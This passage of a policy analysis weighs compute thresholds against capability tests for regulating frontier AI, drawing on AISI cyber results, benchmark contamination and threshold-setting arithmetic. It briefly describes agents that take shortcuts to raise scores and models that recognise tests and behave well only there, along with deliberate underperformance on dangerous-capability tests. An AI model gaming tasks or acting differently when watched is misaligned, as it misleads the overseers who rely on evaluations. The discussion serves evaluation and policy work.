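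Tools and harnesses are even harder to capture in a FLOP count. Astra's better harness required no extra training and used fewer tokens on the games Astra solved with both harnesses. Even a rule that counted inference would therefore have recorded less compute for the more capable set-up on those games.

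## Do general benchmarks show the capabilities that safety thresholds are about?

Capability thresholds concern specific abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or automating AI research. Comparisons within a compute class mostly use general benchmarks, because more models have scores on them. General scores and dangerous abilities tend to rise together, so a general score is a reasonable basis for guessing a model's dangerous abilities, but the guess can be badly wrong for an individual model. Tests of the dangerous abilities also have problems.

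### From a general score to a named ability

MMLU-Pro gives a model a question and ten possible answers, while a weapons threshold concerns how much the model would help someone with limited training do practical work. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tried to measure this help directly. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, AI models made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus as with the internet alone. That ratio could mean a rise from 2% to 10% or from 15% to 75%, and it depends on who the people are and what other help they have.

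AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that models reached its expert baseline for open-ended chemistry and biology questions in 2024 and now exceed it by up to 60%. An even higher score on such a test would be weak evidence that a novice could succeed in a laboratory with a model's help.

Scores on AI research tasks can also mislead because an agent may raise its score by taking a shortcut instead of doing the research. *BAITBENCH* (2026) plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks to measure this behaviour.

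Even when general and dangerous abilities are closely related, a large class will probably contain exceptions. Suppose general ability and hacking ability have a correlation of 0.8 across a class, and both follow a normal distribution. Among models with the same general ability, the standard deviation of hacking ability is then

√(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6

in units of the standard deviation for the whole class. Take an invented model, Fir, with an average general score. To be more than one standard deviation above the class mean in hacking, Fir must be 1/0.6, or 1.67, of these smaller standard deviations above what its general score predicts. The chance of that is about 5%. If models in the class solve 14 of the 40 hacking exercises on average, with a standard deviation of 6, this is the chance that Fir reaches the threshold of 20.

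| Correlation within the class | Chance that one average model is more than one standard deviation above the mean in hacking | Number expected among 30 average models | Chance of at least one among 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 11% | 3.2 | 96% |
| 0.8 | 5% | 1.4 | 77% |
| 0.9 | 1% | 0.3 | 28% |
| 0.95 | 0.07% | 0.02 | 2% |

A correlation of 0.8 is plausible. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports the scores of 33 models on four general benchmarks. The first principal component explained 69% of the variation, so a typical benchmark's correlation with it was about 0.83 (the square root of 0.69). This is only a rough guide to the correlation for hacking or biology. The component is made from the same four benchmarks, which raises the correlation,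 but some of the tests malfunctioned, which probably lowers it.

The correlation between general ability and hacking is also probably weaker within a class than across all models. If it were 0.95 overall, it would fall to about 0.84 in a class where general ability varied half as much, assuming general ability predicted hacking equally well there. Training compute is little help in identifying exceptions to this correlation, because only one main component of benchmark scores clearly rises with compute.

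### Hacking ability in 2026

AISI measures a model's hacking ability by the length of the tasks it can complete, where length is the time a human expert would need. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* uses the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time with 2.5 million tokens per task. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, which raises yearly growth from about 2.8-fold to 5.9-fold. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

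These results show how quickly a forecast for one dangerous ability can go out of date. They are weaker evidence that hacking ability has diverged from other abilities, because AISI plotted it against time rather than against general scores or compute. AISI also calculates that the length of software tasks models can complete in METR's tests had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, which is close to its own February estimate for hacking. AISI can't yet tell whether the two newer models mark a faster trend.

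Hacking ability can also change between versions of one model. A later checkpoint (a saved version) of Mythos Preview did better than the one AISI had tested before, and became the first model to complete both of AISI's cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. A database would probably list one compute figure for both checkpoints.

Abilities diverge more clearly in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which compares two open-weight models with earlier closed ones on 70 separate hacking tasks and a 32-step attack on a simulated company network.

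| Open-weight model | Comparable closed model, separate tasks | Comparable closed model, simulated attack |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, released 4 months earlier | Claude Opus 4.5, released almost 7 months earlier |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier |

AISI summarises the gap as 4 to 7 months. But V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on the separate tasks and did worse than the weaker Sonnet 4.5 on the simulated attack, so its ranking depends on which kind of hacking matters. AISI treats the attack results as weaker evidence because they come from few simulations. A model may also stall because it can't sustain a long task rather than because it lacks hacking skill.

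AISI doesn't infer anything about other abilities from these results, so a regulator can't assume that the same models are 4 to 7 months behind in biology. The gap is also hard to convert into a difference in compute, because the closed models' developers haven't disclosed how much they used.

A later comparison found a wider gap on harder work. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes a joint test by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, was far behind the leading American models on offensive cyber tasks, although it outperformed GLM-5.2. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain the gap, which would fit the view that distilled models do better on familiar benchmarks than on demanding work. However, the two comparisons used different tests and different American models,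 so they don't show that the gap grew.

Tests that seem to measure the same skill can rank models differently. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) compares how 23 cybersecurity tasks rank ten models, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and −1 when one reverses the other. Two tasks on identifying who was behind an attack had a τ of 0.24, which means that, ignoring ties, they put about 17 of the 45 pairs of models in opposite orders. With only ten models, some of this disagreement could be due to chance. The paper also finds one dominant component across all the tasks, so their scores share a good deal of information.

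### Narrow biological models

Models that work only on DNA or protein sequences can't take general tests like MMLU, so general scores can't show what these models can do. Their training compute is hard to interpret too. A hypothetical DNA model with 7 billion parameters and a trillion training tokens would take about 4.2 × 10^22 FLOP to train, less than half the separate threshold for biological models in the revoked US executive order. A language model trained with that much compute would be weak by current standards, but we can't infer from this what the DNA model can do, because the two models learn from different data and the scaling laws for predicting text don't establish how well a model of the same size can design a protein.

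*Data-Centric AI Governance* (Gupta, Walker and colleagues, 2024) argues that small models can match large ones in narrow and possibly risky areas if they have sufficiently specific data. Its example is image segmentation, which means marking which part of a picture belongs to which object. UniLSeg, with 170 million parameters, scored 81.7 on a standard test, while PaliGemma, a general model with 3 billion, scored 73.4. This supports the argument about specialisation, but it isn't evidence about pathogens, and it compares parameters rather than training compute.

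AISI's biology results come from general-purpose models, so they don't show what a DNA model adds. To find that out, testers would have to check whether the model's designs work and compare them with what existing software can produce. Gupta and colleagues point out that computational drug discovery has been normal practice since the 1980s, so a useful biological design doesn't by itself prove a new risk. A language model could also help a novice use a specialised biological model, in which case testing either one alone would understate the risk.

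### How the tests go wrong

Testing directly for a dangerous ability avoids inferring it from a general score, but the test must be sound, and benchmarks often aren't. JRC's *AI benchmarking nine challenges and way forward* (2025) summarises a review of about 110 studies and reports concerns about using benchmarks to assess safety and systemic risks.

Some tests have become too easy. AISI's hacking suite has only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five every time. Without the limit of 2.5 million tokens, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. AISI keeps the limit so that it can still compare models, and accepts that this understates what they can do.

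Hobbhahn and colleagues would call a benchmark saturated once the three best models score within one percentage point of its maximum. Errors in the answer key can hide saturation. If 4% of the answers in the key are wrong, a model that gets every question right scores only 96%. Hobbhahn and colleagues would therefore let the regulator lower the maximum.

Contamination occurs when a model has trained on a test's questions or answers. Developers can search their training data for exact copies, but *BAITBENCH* cites work showing that these searches miss paraphrased questions. Outsiders can't search without the data, and *Position* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) finds that most models have no public figures on how much their training data overlap with the tests.

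Contamination makes a model look more dangerous than it is, which can hide a real increase in skill in the next model. If Alder and Birch had each solved 18 hacking exercises because they had seen the answers, a new model that solved 18 through real skill would not stand out.

### Training on the test task

Developers can also improve scores without using any test questions. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) describe a growing set of ways to use knowledge of the test when training a model, such as including many multiple-choice questions in the training data. They call this "training on the test task" and don't regard it as malpractice. But it makes comparisons unfair, because a model that has practised the format will beat an equally able one that hasn't.

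The effect is large enough to change the apparent relation between compute and capability. On MMLU, newer models seemed to get more from their training compute than older ones. But after Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned every model on the same task data before testing it, old and new models followed the same scaling law. Some of the gain that analysts attribute to better algorithms may therefore come from better preparation for the tests. Sudden jumps in ability also largely disappeared, and accuracy began to rise at much smaller scales.

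In later work, *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) again trained every model for each test before comparing them, and found that this made benchmarks agree. In his account of the work, Zhang (2026) reports that the 24 benchmarks ranked the 61 models rather differently under ordinary testing, with an average τ of 0.52, which means that two benchmarks put about a quarter of the pairs of models in opposite orders. After equal preparation, a single number per model explained almost all of the differences in scores.

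This is the best argument for relying on a general score, because it suggests that much of the apparent variety among models comes from differences in familiarity with particular tests. But it applies only to models that have all been prepared in the same way. If Cedar's developer had trained it on security tasks for months and Alder's hadn't, people using the released models would find a real difference between them. The method also needs suitable training material for every test, and nobody would want to distribute such material for biological weapons.

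*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) introduces a way to prepare models for a benchmark with almost no training material. The model first trains on one question with a known answer. It then answers each benchmark question many times, and reinforcement learning rewards it for agreeing with its most common answer, whether or not that answer is correct.

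The researchers applied this to a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model and to versions others had fine-tuned for reasoning. The fine-tuned versions' reported scores were 27 points higher on average, but this lead almost vanished once all the models had the same preparation. Some versions distilled from DeepSeek-R1 stayed ahead, so distillation probably gave them some real ability. These models are small and specialised, so the result may not hold for the much heavier reasoning training of frontier models.

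Scores on a test of clinical decisions were low at first, but became comparable to human doctors' after the same kind of preparation. A model may likewise do poorly on a test of dangerous abilities only because the test is unfamiliar. If the model is open-weight, an attacker could give it the practice it lacked.

### Weak elicitation and models that recognise a test

Models can score poorly for reasons unrelated to ability. Hobbhahn and colleagues rank DeepSeek-R1 31st of 33 models, below the much older Llama 2 7B, because it kept running out of tokens before answering, and they say this part of the test was broken. Epoch AI found that three models scored 13% to 15% on GPQA Diamond, below the 25% expected from random guessing, because they didn't put their answers in the required format.

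Less obvious differences in settings also matter. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI measured 55%. At 12 points per tenfold increase in compute, that 10-point gap is equivalent to nearly seven times the training compute. Inference budgets and harnesses can have even larger effects, as Astra's results showed. AISI made no special effort to draw out the full ability of GLM-5.2 or V4-Pro, and expects that it slightly underestimated them.

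A model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested, and *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) warns that test results might then not predict its behaviour in real use. The test may still be fair if the model recognises it because the task looks suspicious, since the same task would look suspicious in real use. But if the model recognises the test from its artificial surroundings, it may behave well only in the test. The AISI researchers collected records of real use to help separate these two causes.

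### What a comparison within a class cancels

A comparison removes an error only if the error affects every model equally. We can write a model's measured score as

measured score = true ability + shared error + individual error

Subtracting one model's score from another's removes the shared error and leaves the individual ones.

| Problem | When the comparison cancels it | When it remains |
|---|---|---|
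| Saturated test | It doesn't, because strong models bunch together near the maximum | Whenever the models differ in ability above the level the test can measure |
| Contamination | Every model gained equally from seeing the test | A newer model has had more time to encounter a public test |
| Training on the test task | Every model had similar practice | Developers prepared their models differently |
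| Weak elicitation | The set-up costs every model the same | It suits some models better than others |
| Recognising a test | Every model reacts in the same way | Only some models recognise the test or change their behaviour |

Models in the same compute class can come from different developers and years, so being in the same class does little to make these errors equal. Successive models from one developer are more likely to have similar errors.

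A shared error still matters when a safety framework compares scores with a fixed threshold. Suppose the threshold is 20 hacking exercises and three models can solve 12, 16 and 22, but a poor harness lowers each score by six. The measured scores are 6, 10 and 16, which keeps the order and gaps right but puts all three models below the threshold. An analyst could correctly conclude that the models differ by at most ten exercises and still miss that the third model needs stronger safeguards.

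### The Joint Research Centre's proposals

In October 2025, the JRC released six external studies to help the European Commission apply the AI Act. Two of them deal with benchmarks. None of the six represents the Commission's position.

Hobbhahn and colleagues propose using general benchmarks instead of training compute to decide whether a model is among the most advanced. They would combine several benchmarks into one score, with weights from principal component analysis. In their example, they write each result as a fraction, multiply it by its weight (3.27 for GPQA Diamond, 2.60 for MMLU-Pro, 2.30 for MATH Level 5 and 1.98 for the programming test HumanEval), add up the products and subtract 5.25.

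A regulator would choose a reference model and use its score as the threshold. In the paper's example, the reference model is GPT-4o, which scores 0.99. Weak models could be exempted early, for instance if they scored below 65% on MMLU-Pro. DeepSeek-R1 is a strong model, but the faulty test gave it 50%, so this rule would have exempted it at the first step.

The combined ranking changed little when the researchers removed any one benchmark or added random errors of about 5 points. This is evidence that the method measures general ability consistently, but it doesn't establish that the ranking reflects danger. Hobbhahn and colleagues leave open whether their method is suitable for identifying systemic risk, and say that coding benchmarks would not effectively assess biological ability.

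They also consider developers who deliberately get low scores. One deterrent is that customers would take a low score as a sign of a poor product. This may work for general benchmarks, but few customers would choose a model for its score on a bioweapons test, so a developer would lose little by doing badly on one. Another of their safeguards would still help. If the regulator gets a substantially better result with the same methods, the regulator's result counts.

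Vanschoren (2025) argues in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* that general benchmark scores are not enough, because a model below the frontier may still be able to help with a nuclear attack or a cyberattack. He proposes classifying models by both general capability and targeted safety tests. To limit costs, he would first give every model general benchmarks and brief tests for manipulation and loss of control. Only models that did well enough, or were meant for high-risk uses, would then take the tests for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

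This first stage could exclude the models that the targeted tests are supposed to find. If Fir's general score were just below the cut-off, Fir would not be given the hacking test, even if it could solve 25 of the exercises. The exception for high-risk uses would help only if somebody knew about Fir's special skill or its developer had declared a high-risk use.

Vanschoren considers cybersecurity tests quite mature, but says those for manipulation and loss of control are at an early stage. He also counts AI Luminate as a safety benchmark, although it measures something different: how well a model resists prompts that ask for dangerous or illegal output, across 12 kinds of harm. A good score shows that the model refuses such requests, not that it is unable to fulfil them. AISI notes that people who have a model's weights can often remove these refusals easily.

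## How should a threshold be set when compute is uncertain and classes contain outliers?

A compute threshold can result in a harmless model being tested or a dangerous one going untested. People who disagree about compute thresholds mostly accept that both errors happen, but they differ over which matters more and whether anything other than compute could be used, before a model exists, to decide if it should be tested.

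### The case for a crude first filter

Heim and Koessler would use compute to trigger only light duties that a regulator can lift later, such as notification and evaluation, and reserve burdensome safeguards for models identified by capability tests. Regulators in other fields already use similar thresholds. The US Environmental Protection Agency first checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and carries out a full ecological risk assessment only if it does. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to assess systemic risks once they average 45 million monthly users in the EU, although a platform with 44 million may be no safer.

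*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from the Institute for Law and AI, takes a similar view and stresses that capability tests can easily mislead. A developer can train a model to do badly on a known test while keeping the ability being tested, but can't easily cut training compute without making the model worse. Test results also come too late to help a developer decide how well to protect a model during training.

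The main weakness of using a compute threshold as a filter is that it can let dangerous models through. The gain from GPT-4o to o1 on GPQA Diamond was equivalent to more than two compute classes, although some of it came from longer answers. This makes Heim and Koessler's 2024 claims look optimistic. They wrote that models below a compute threshold were highly unlikely to cause large-scale harm, and that post-training was unlikely to let a model skip several generations of scaling.

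Specialised models are a separate problem. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool that found tens of thousands of toxic molecules in under six hours when its users set it to search for them. Heim and Koessler would leave some such cases to other rules. That is reasonable where other rules exist, but the three American state laws have no separate threshold for biological models.

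### The case that compute tracks risk poorly

Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab Cohere For AI, set out the best-known objection to compute thresholds in a 2024 essay. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy primer that draws on her essay, contrasts them with thresholds such as the one for low birth weight, where doctors have good evidence of a direct link to harm. Better data, fine-tuning, distillation and tools can raise a model's capability with little extra training compute, and its risk also depends on how people use it. The primer warns that compute thresholds could encourage developers to manipulate their FLOP totals and draw attention away from harms already happening. Cohere develops language models, so it has an interest in how they are regulated.

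The primer's examples support its argument only weakly because they compare parameters rather than training compute. It cites small models that outperform much larger ones, such as the 8-billion-parameter Aya 23 and the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM. But a smaller model can take more compute to train. A model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens takes about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, more than the 5.3 × 10^23 for one with 176 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens. Later evidence that models with similar training compute vary widely in capability supports Hooker's view better.

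Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker's criticism overlooks the threshold's purpose, because a filter doesn't have to rank models by risk. This addresses the complaint that some large models are harmless, but not the complaint that some models below the threshold are capable. Cohere itself suggests changing thresholds over time, adding other measures and clarifying the counting rules, rather than simply abolishing compute thresholds. The defenders accept much of this, and the two sides now disagree mainly about how much should depend on compute alone.

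### The top twenty, or a much lower limit

Erben and colleagues would use compute to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models rather than to track a fixed level of capability. As methods improve, a regulator who kept lowering the threshold to follow a fixed level would have to assess more and more models, including old ones. They would raise the EU threshold to 10^26 FLOP and review it twice a year. A threshold meant to last six months should allow for roughly a doubling in frontier training compute.

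A threshold based on rank would suit a regulator with a small staff and give early warning of new abilities. But a model that can help someone make a pathogen remains dangerous even when fifty others are more capable, unless society has improved its defences in the meantime, which Erben and colleagues think may happen. There may not be much time to do so. If the compute needed for an ability falls threefold a year, an ability that first appears at 10^26 FLOP will be achievable at 10^25 in about 25 months.

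They also say that compute thresholds would become ineffective if developers kept reusing the same base models and improved them through post-training that uses little compute. They saw no sign of this when they wrote. GPT-5, which probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, looks like at least a partial example.

At the other extreme, MIRI proposes an international agreement that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitor those above 10^22. MIRI argues for a low limit because nobody knows how much compute a superintelligent system would need. The limit would rule out new models on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, which MIRI doesn't consider dangerous in the relevant sense. A filter set this low would only lead to extra tests, but a ban prevents useful models from being trained. The agreement would also restrict research on better algorithms, because otherwise models trained with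 10^24 FLOP would become more capable every year. A country that adopted the compute limit without the research restrictions would get much less protection.

Researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind suggest that regulators could also focus on companies or applications. Rules for a whole company would avoid arguments about which FLOP to count, and could cover changes in post-training and tools. But the regulator would still need a way to choose the companies, and a choice based on size or spending would miss a small firm with a dangerous model. Rules for applications suit problems such as discrimination in hiring, and Heim and Koessler also prefer them for such problems. But these rules do little to stop someone who downloads a model and uses it privately to plan an attack.

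### A rule for uncertain estimates

Suppose a regulator wants to test every model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP but has only an outside estimate of each model's compute. Testing is worthwhile when:

p × M > E

A regulator should evaluate a model when the chance that its true compute exceeds the threshold, multiplied by the cost of missing such a model, is greater than the cost of an evaluation. If a miss costs 20 times as much as an evaluation, the regulator should test every model with more than a 5% chance of exceeding the threshold.

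The confidence grades make this easy to apply because a 90% interval leaves a 5% chance that the true figure is above its upper end. The regulator can divide 10^26 by the grade's factor (3, 10 or 31) to find the lowest estimate that calls for a test. The table also lists results for other cost ratios, again assuming log-normal errors.

| Cost of a miss, in evaluations | Chance that justifies a test | Test from, confident estimate | Test from, likely estimate | Test from, speculative estimate |
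|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 1.0 × 10^26 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 1.0 × 10^26 |
| 5 | 20% | 5.7 × 10^25 | 3.1 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 20 | 5% | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 3.2 × 10^24 |
| 100 | 1% | 2.1 × 10^25 | 3.9 × 10^24 | 7.8 × 10^23 |

An analyst who only checks whether the best estimate exceeds 10^26 is using the first row, which treats a miss as only twice as bad as an evaluation. If a miss is 20 times as bad, the regulator would test Birch (5 × 10^25 FLOP) whatever the grade of its estimate. It would test Alder (2 × 10^25) if the estimate were graded likely or speculative, but not if it were graded confident.

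The ratio of 20 is only an illustration. How bad a miss is depends on how often models above the threshold are dangerous, how much harm they could do, and whether a test would find the danger in time for someone to act. Regulators will disagree about all of these, but they can at least state the ratio they use.

It is often cheaper for the regulator to ask for the developer's records before testing a model. If Birch's estimate is confident, there is a 15% chance that its compute exceeds 10^26 FLOP. Suppose that obtaining and checking the records costs a twentieth as much as an evaluation and establishes whether Birch exceeds that level. The expected cost is then 0.05 + 0.15 = 0.20 times that of an evaluation, compared with the full cost if the regulator tests Birch straight away. Developers would gain too, because if their records gave a 90% interval of a factor of 1.3 either way, the rule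 would require a test only from about 7.7 × 10^25 FLOP.

This works only if the records are reliable. Besides comparing hardware-based estimates with operation counts, regulators could protect whistleblowers and ask cloud providers for usage data, as Erben and colleagues suggest.

Erben and colleagues would also investigate models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. This would include some models from honest developers. If the 41-fold spread on MMLU-Pro follows a normal distribution on a logarithmic scale, about 6% of models perform as if they were trained with at least ten times their actual compute. The investigations would still be worthwhile, because the developer has either under-reported its compute or found a much better method, and a safety regulator would want to know about both.

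### Capable models that are truly below the threshold

The rule's main flaw is that it treats every model below 10^26 FLOP as safe, and better compute figures can't fix that. DeepSeek's V4-Pro took about 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP to pre-train. Because DeepSeek disclosed the model's size and number of training tokens, the regulator can be almost certain that its compute is below 10^26 FLOP, so it wouldn't test the model under the rule. Yet V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5 on AISI's separate hacking tasks.

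If DeepSeek had not disclosed those numbers and outsiders had made a speculative estimate of 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP, V4-Pro would have had about a 13% chance of exceeding the threshold, and the rule would have required a test. Disclosure therefore exempts the model from testing without making it safer.

To avoid this, the regulator can replace p with d, the chance that the model has a dangerous ability, given everything known about it:

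d × H > E

If missing a dangerous model costs 500 times as much as an evaluation, and a model has a 2% chance of being dangerous, the expected cost of not testing it is ten times the cost of testing it. The model is therefore worth testing even if it was trained with only 5 × 10^24 FLOP. Compute still affects the probability that a model is dangerous, but so do its release date, the developer's post-training and the model's scores.

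A compute class could justify skipping the test only if it showed that d was very small. If none of n comparable models has the ability, the 95% upper limit on d is 3/n, which is below E/H only when n is more than 3H/E. That means more than 60 models if a miss is 20 times as bad as running an evaluation, and more than 1,500 if it is 500 times as bad. The 33 models listed above 10^25 FLOP in 2025 would be enough only if H/E were below 11, even if good tests had found the ability in none of them. A regulator could use a best guess for d instead of this cautious limit, but with so few models, the guess would depend heavily on what the regulator believed beforehand.

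### Fixed and moving thresholds

The burden a threshold imposes depends on how many models it covers. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that number by assuming that total AI compute grows about 4.1-fold a year. They assigned 40% of it to training released models in 2025–2026 and 30% in 2027–2028, then divided that share between large and small training runs in the same proportions as in 2017–2023. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) instead projects the size of the largest run, the number of models released each year and how many of them are close to the largest in size.

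The first three rows below are Kumar and Manning's forecasts, with 90% intervals. The last two are Epoch AI's, with ranges from its conservative scenario to its aggressive one.

| Models covered | Date | Median forecast | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP | Total by the end of 2028 | 165 | 103–306 |
| Above 10^26 FLOP | Total by the end of 2028 | 81 | 45–148 |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest run | Each year, 2025–2028 | 14–16 | 6–35 |
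| Above 10^26 FLOP | Total by the start of 2027 | About 30 | About 10–80 |
| Above 10^26 FLOP | Total by 2030 | 235 | 61–528 |

Both forecasts use Epoch AI's database of notable models, so they aren't independent. They probably undercount models well below the frontier. When Epoch AI made its projection, at least 324 models were probably above 10^23 FLOP, but only 156 of them counted as notable. On the other hand, Kumar and Manning point out that EU and American rules wouldn't cover models available only elsewhere, such as in China. Missing compute figures for closed models make it hard to check how either forecast has done in 2026.

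The forecasts suggest that poor compute data could roughly double the number of models a regulator has to test. With accurate figures, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would cover 81 models by the end of 2028, according to Kumar and Manning's median forecast. If every estimate were only "likely" and missing a model were as bad as running 20 evaluations, the regulator would have to test models from 10^25 FLOP upward, which would raise the number to about 165.

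A relative threshold, set at a tenth of the largest training run, would keep the number of models covered each year roughly steady and close to the 10 to 20 that Erben and colleagues have in mind. But it depends on the size of the largest run, which leading developers often keep secret. If the largest known run is 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold would be set at 5 × 10^25, even if an undisclosed run of 3 × 10^27 meant it should be 3 × 10^26. Erben and colleagues warn that companies could influence such a threshold through what they choose to disclose, and that developers would find it harder to plan.

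For safety, the bigger problem is that a relative threshold rises while the compute needed for a given ability falls. If the largest run grows 4.5-fold a year and efficiency improves threefold, an ability that now takes exactly the threshold amount of compute could take only 1/13.5 of the threshold a year later. A relative threshold works well for spotting new abilities early, but it offers little protection once models trained with less compute acquire them.

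Lowering a fixed threshold would keep those lower-compute models covered but require many more evaluations. Heim and Koessler say that efficiency gains set only an upper limit on how fast the threshold might need to fall, since better defences could justify a slower fall or even a rise. They would review the threshold at least every few months.

With several thresholds that carry different duties, less would depend on where any one of them is set. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* discusses this option, under which a regulator might require a brief notification at 10^25 FLOP and a full evaluation at 10^26. It also discusses adding a cost test, as in California's vetoed SB 1047, which would have covered models only if their training compute cost more than $100 million. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 estimate of $70 million for 10^26 FLOP, this test would have exempted models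 up to about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP, and that limit would have risen as chips became cheaper.

### Compute alone, or compute or capability

The EU can cover a model because of either its compute or its capabilities, while the American state laws don't cover models on the basis of capabilities. Suppose a compute threshold misses 30% of dangerous models, a short capability test misses 20%, and their errors are independent. A law that requires a full evaluation when a model meets either criterion would miss 6% of dangerous models, while a law that requires a model to meet both would miss 44%.

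The either-or rule is harder to apply. Someone has to run the short test on models below the compute threshold, developers can't be sure before training whether the law will cover them, and a developer may deliberately make its model score low. The short test also needs some tasks from the dangerous fields, or it would miss models like Fir, which is better at hacking than expected from its general score.

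Capability thresholds matter most for narrow biological models. Heim and Koessler note that specialised biological tools take about a hundredth as much training compute as general-purpose models, and that the quality of their data matters much more. A compute threshold low enough to include them might cover a great many laboratories. Regulators would also struggle to verify how much biological data went into a model trained on mixed sources.

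### The class average or its upper boundary

Suppose that models in a class solve 14 of the 40 hacking exercises on average, with a standard deviation of 6, and that the threshold for stronger safeguards is 20. If the results follow a normal distribution, about 16% of the models reach the threshold even though the average is well below it, and about 98% solve no more than 26. For 98% of the models to stay below 20 with the same standard deviation, the average would have to be under 8.

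An analyst deciding whether a class needs testing should use the upper boundary of its scores rather than the average. This will lead to more unnecessary tests, especially if a contaminated score has raised the boundary. The average is still useful for describing how a group of models has progressed.

### When to test again

Heim and Koessler would repeat capability tests periodically and whenever a developer has changed a model so much that it amounts to a new family, but not after every small update. To allow for future improvements in post-training, they suggest that regulators could set the compute threshold about ten times lower. Lowering a threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP would roughly double the number of models covered by the end of 2028, from 81 to 165 on Kumar and Manning's median estimates. Even the lower threshold might not allow for a gain as large as o1's.

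Testing updated versions of models also adds to the workload. Epoch AI counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because they share a pre-training run, but a safety tester would want to examine both. If each of 81 models had three major updates, testing the originals and all the updates would take 324 evaluations.

A developer could reduce this by running a small, fixed set of hacking and biology tasks after each major change, and repeating the full evaluation only if the score rose by more than an agreed amount. Changes to tools and harnesses should count as major even when they involve no training, because a better harness alone raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 by 36 points at maximum effort.

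Open-weight models need a wider margin because other people can keep improving them and the developer can't withdraw them. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* suggests a lower compute threshold for at least some of the duties on such models.

### How to report a class comparison

Anyone who uses a compute class as evidence about safety should report enough for others to check the comparison. The table lists the minimum, using the example of Cedar, the invented model that an analyst excused from testing because Alder and Birch had done poorly. In this version of the example, the class also includes four closed models without compute figures.

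| Item | What to report | Example for Cedar |
|---|---|---|
| Counting rule | The training phases, synthetic data and other models included in the total | European Commission's rule, including private synthetic data |
| Estimate and range | The best estimate, its 90% range and a method that doesn't use benchmark scores | 8 × 10^25 FLOP from chip-hours; range 2.7 × 10^25 to 2.4 × 10^26 |
| Release window | The dates of the models compared, and any adjustment for better methods | Alder and Birch, both released within six months of Cedar; no adjustment |
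| Inference budget | The tokens, attempts, tools and harness given to each model | 10 million tokens, ten attempts and the same harness |
| Excluded models | The models left out, the reason, and any scores they have | Four closed models without compute figures, which solved 12, 15, 18 and 22 exercises |
| Trigger for direct testing | The results that would require a test, chosen before the comparison | At least a 5% chance of exceeding 10^26 FLOP, any model that may belong to the class solving 20 exercises, or post-training on security work |

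Cedar meets two of these triggers. Its true compute has a 37% chance of exceeding 10^26 FLOP, and one of the excluded models solved 22 exercises. The analyst should therefore give Cedar the hacking test, even though Alder and Birch solved only 6 and 8.
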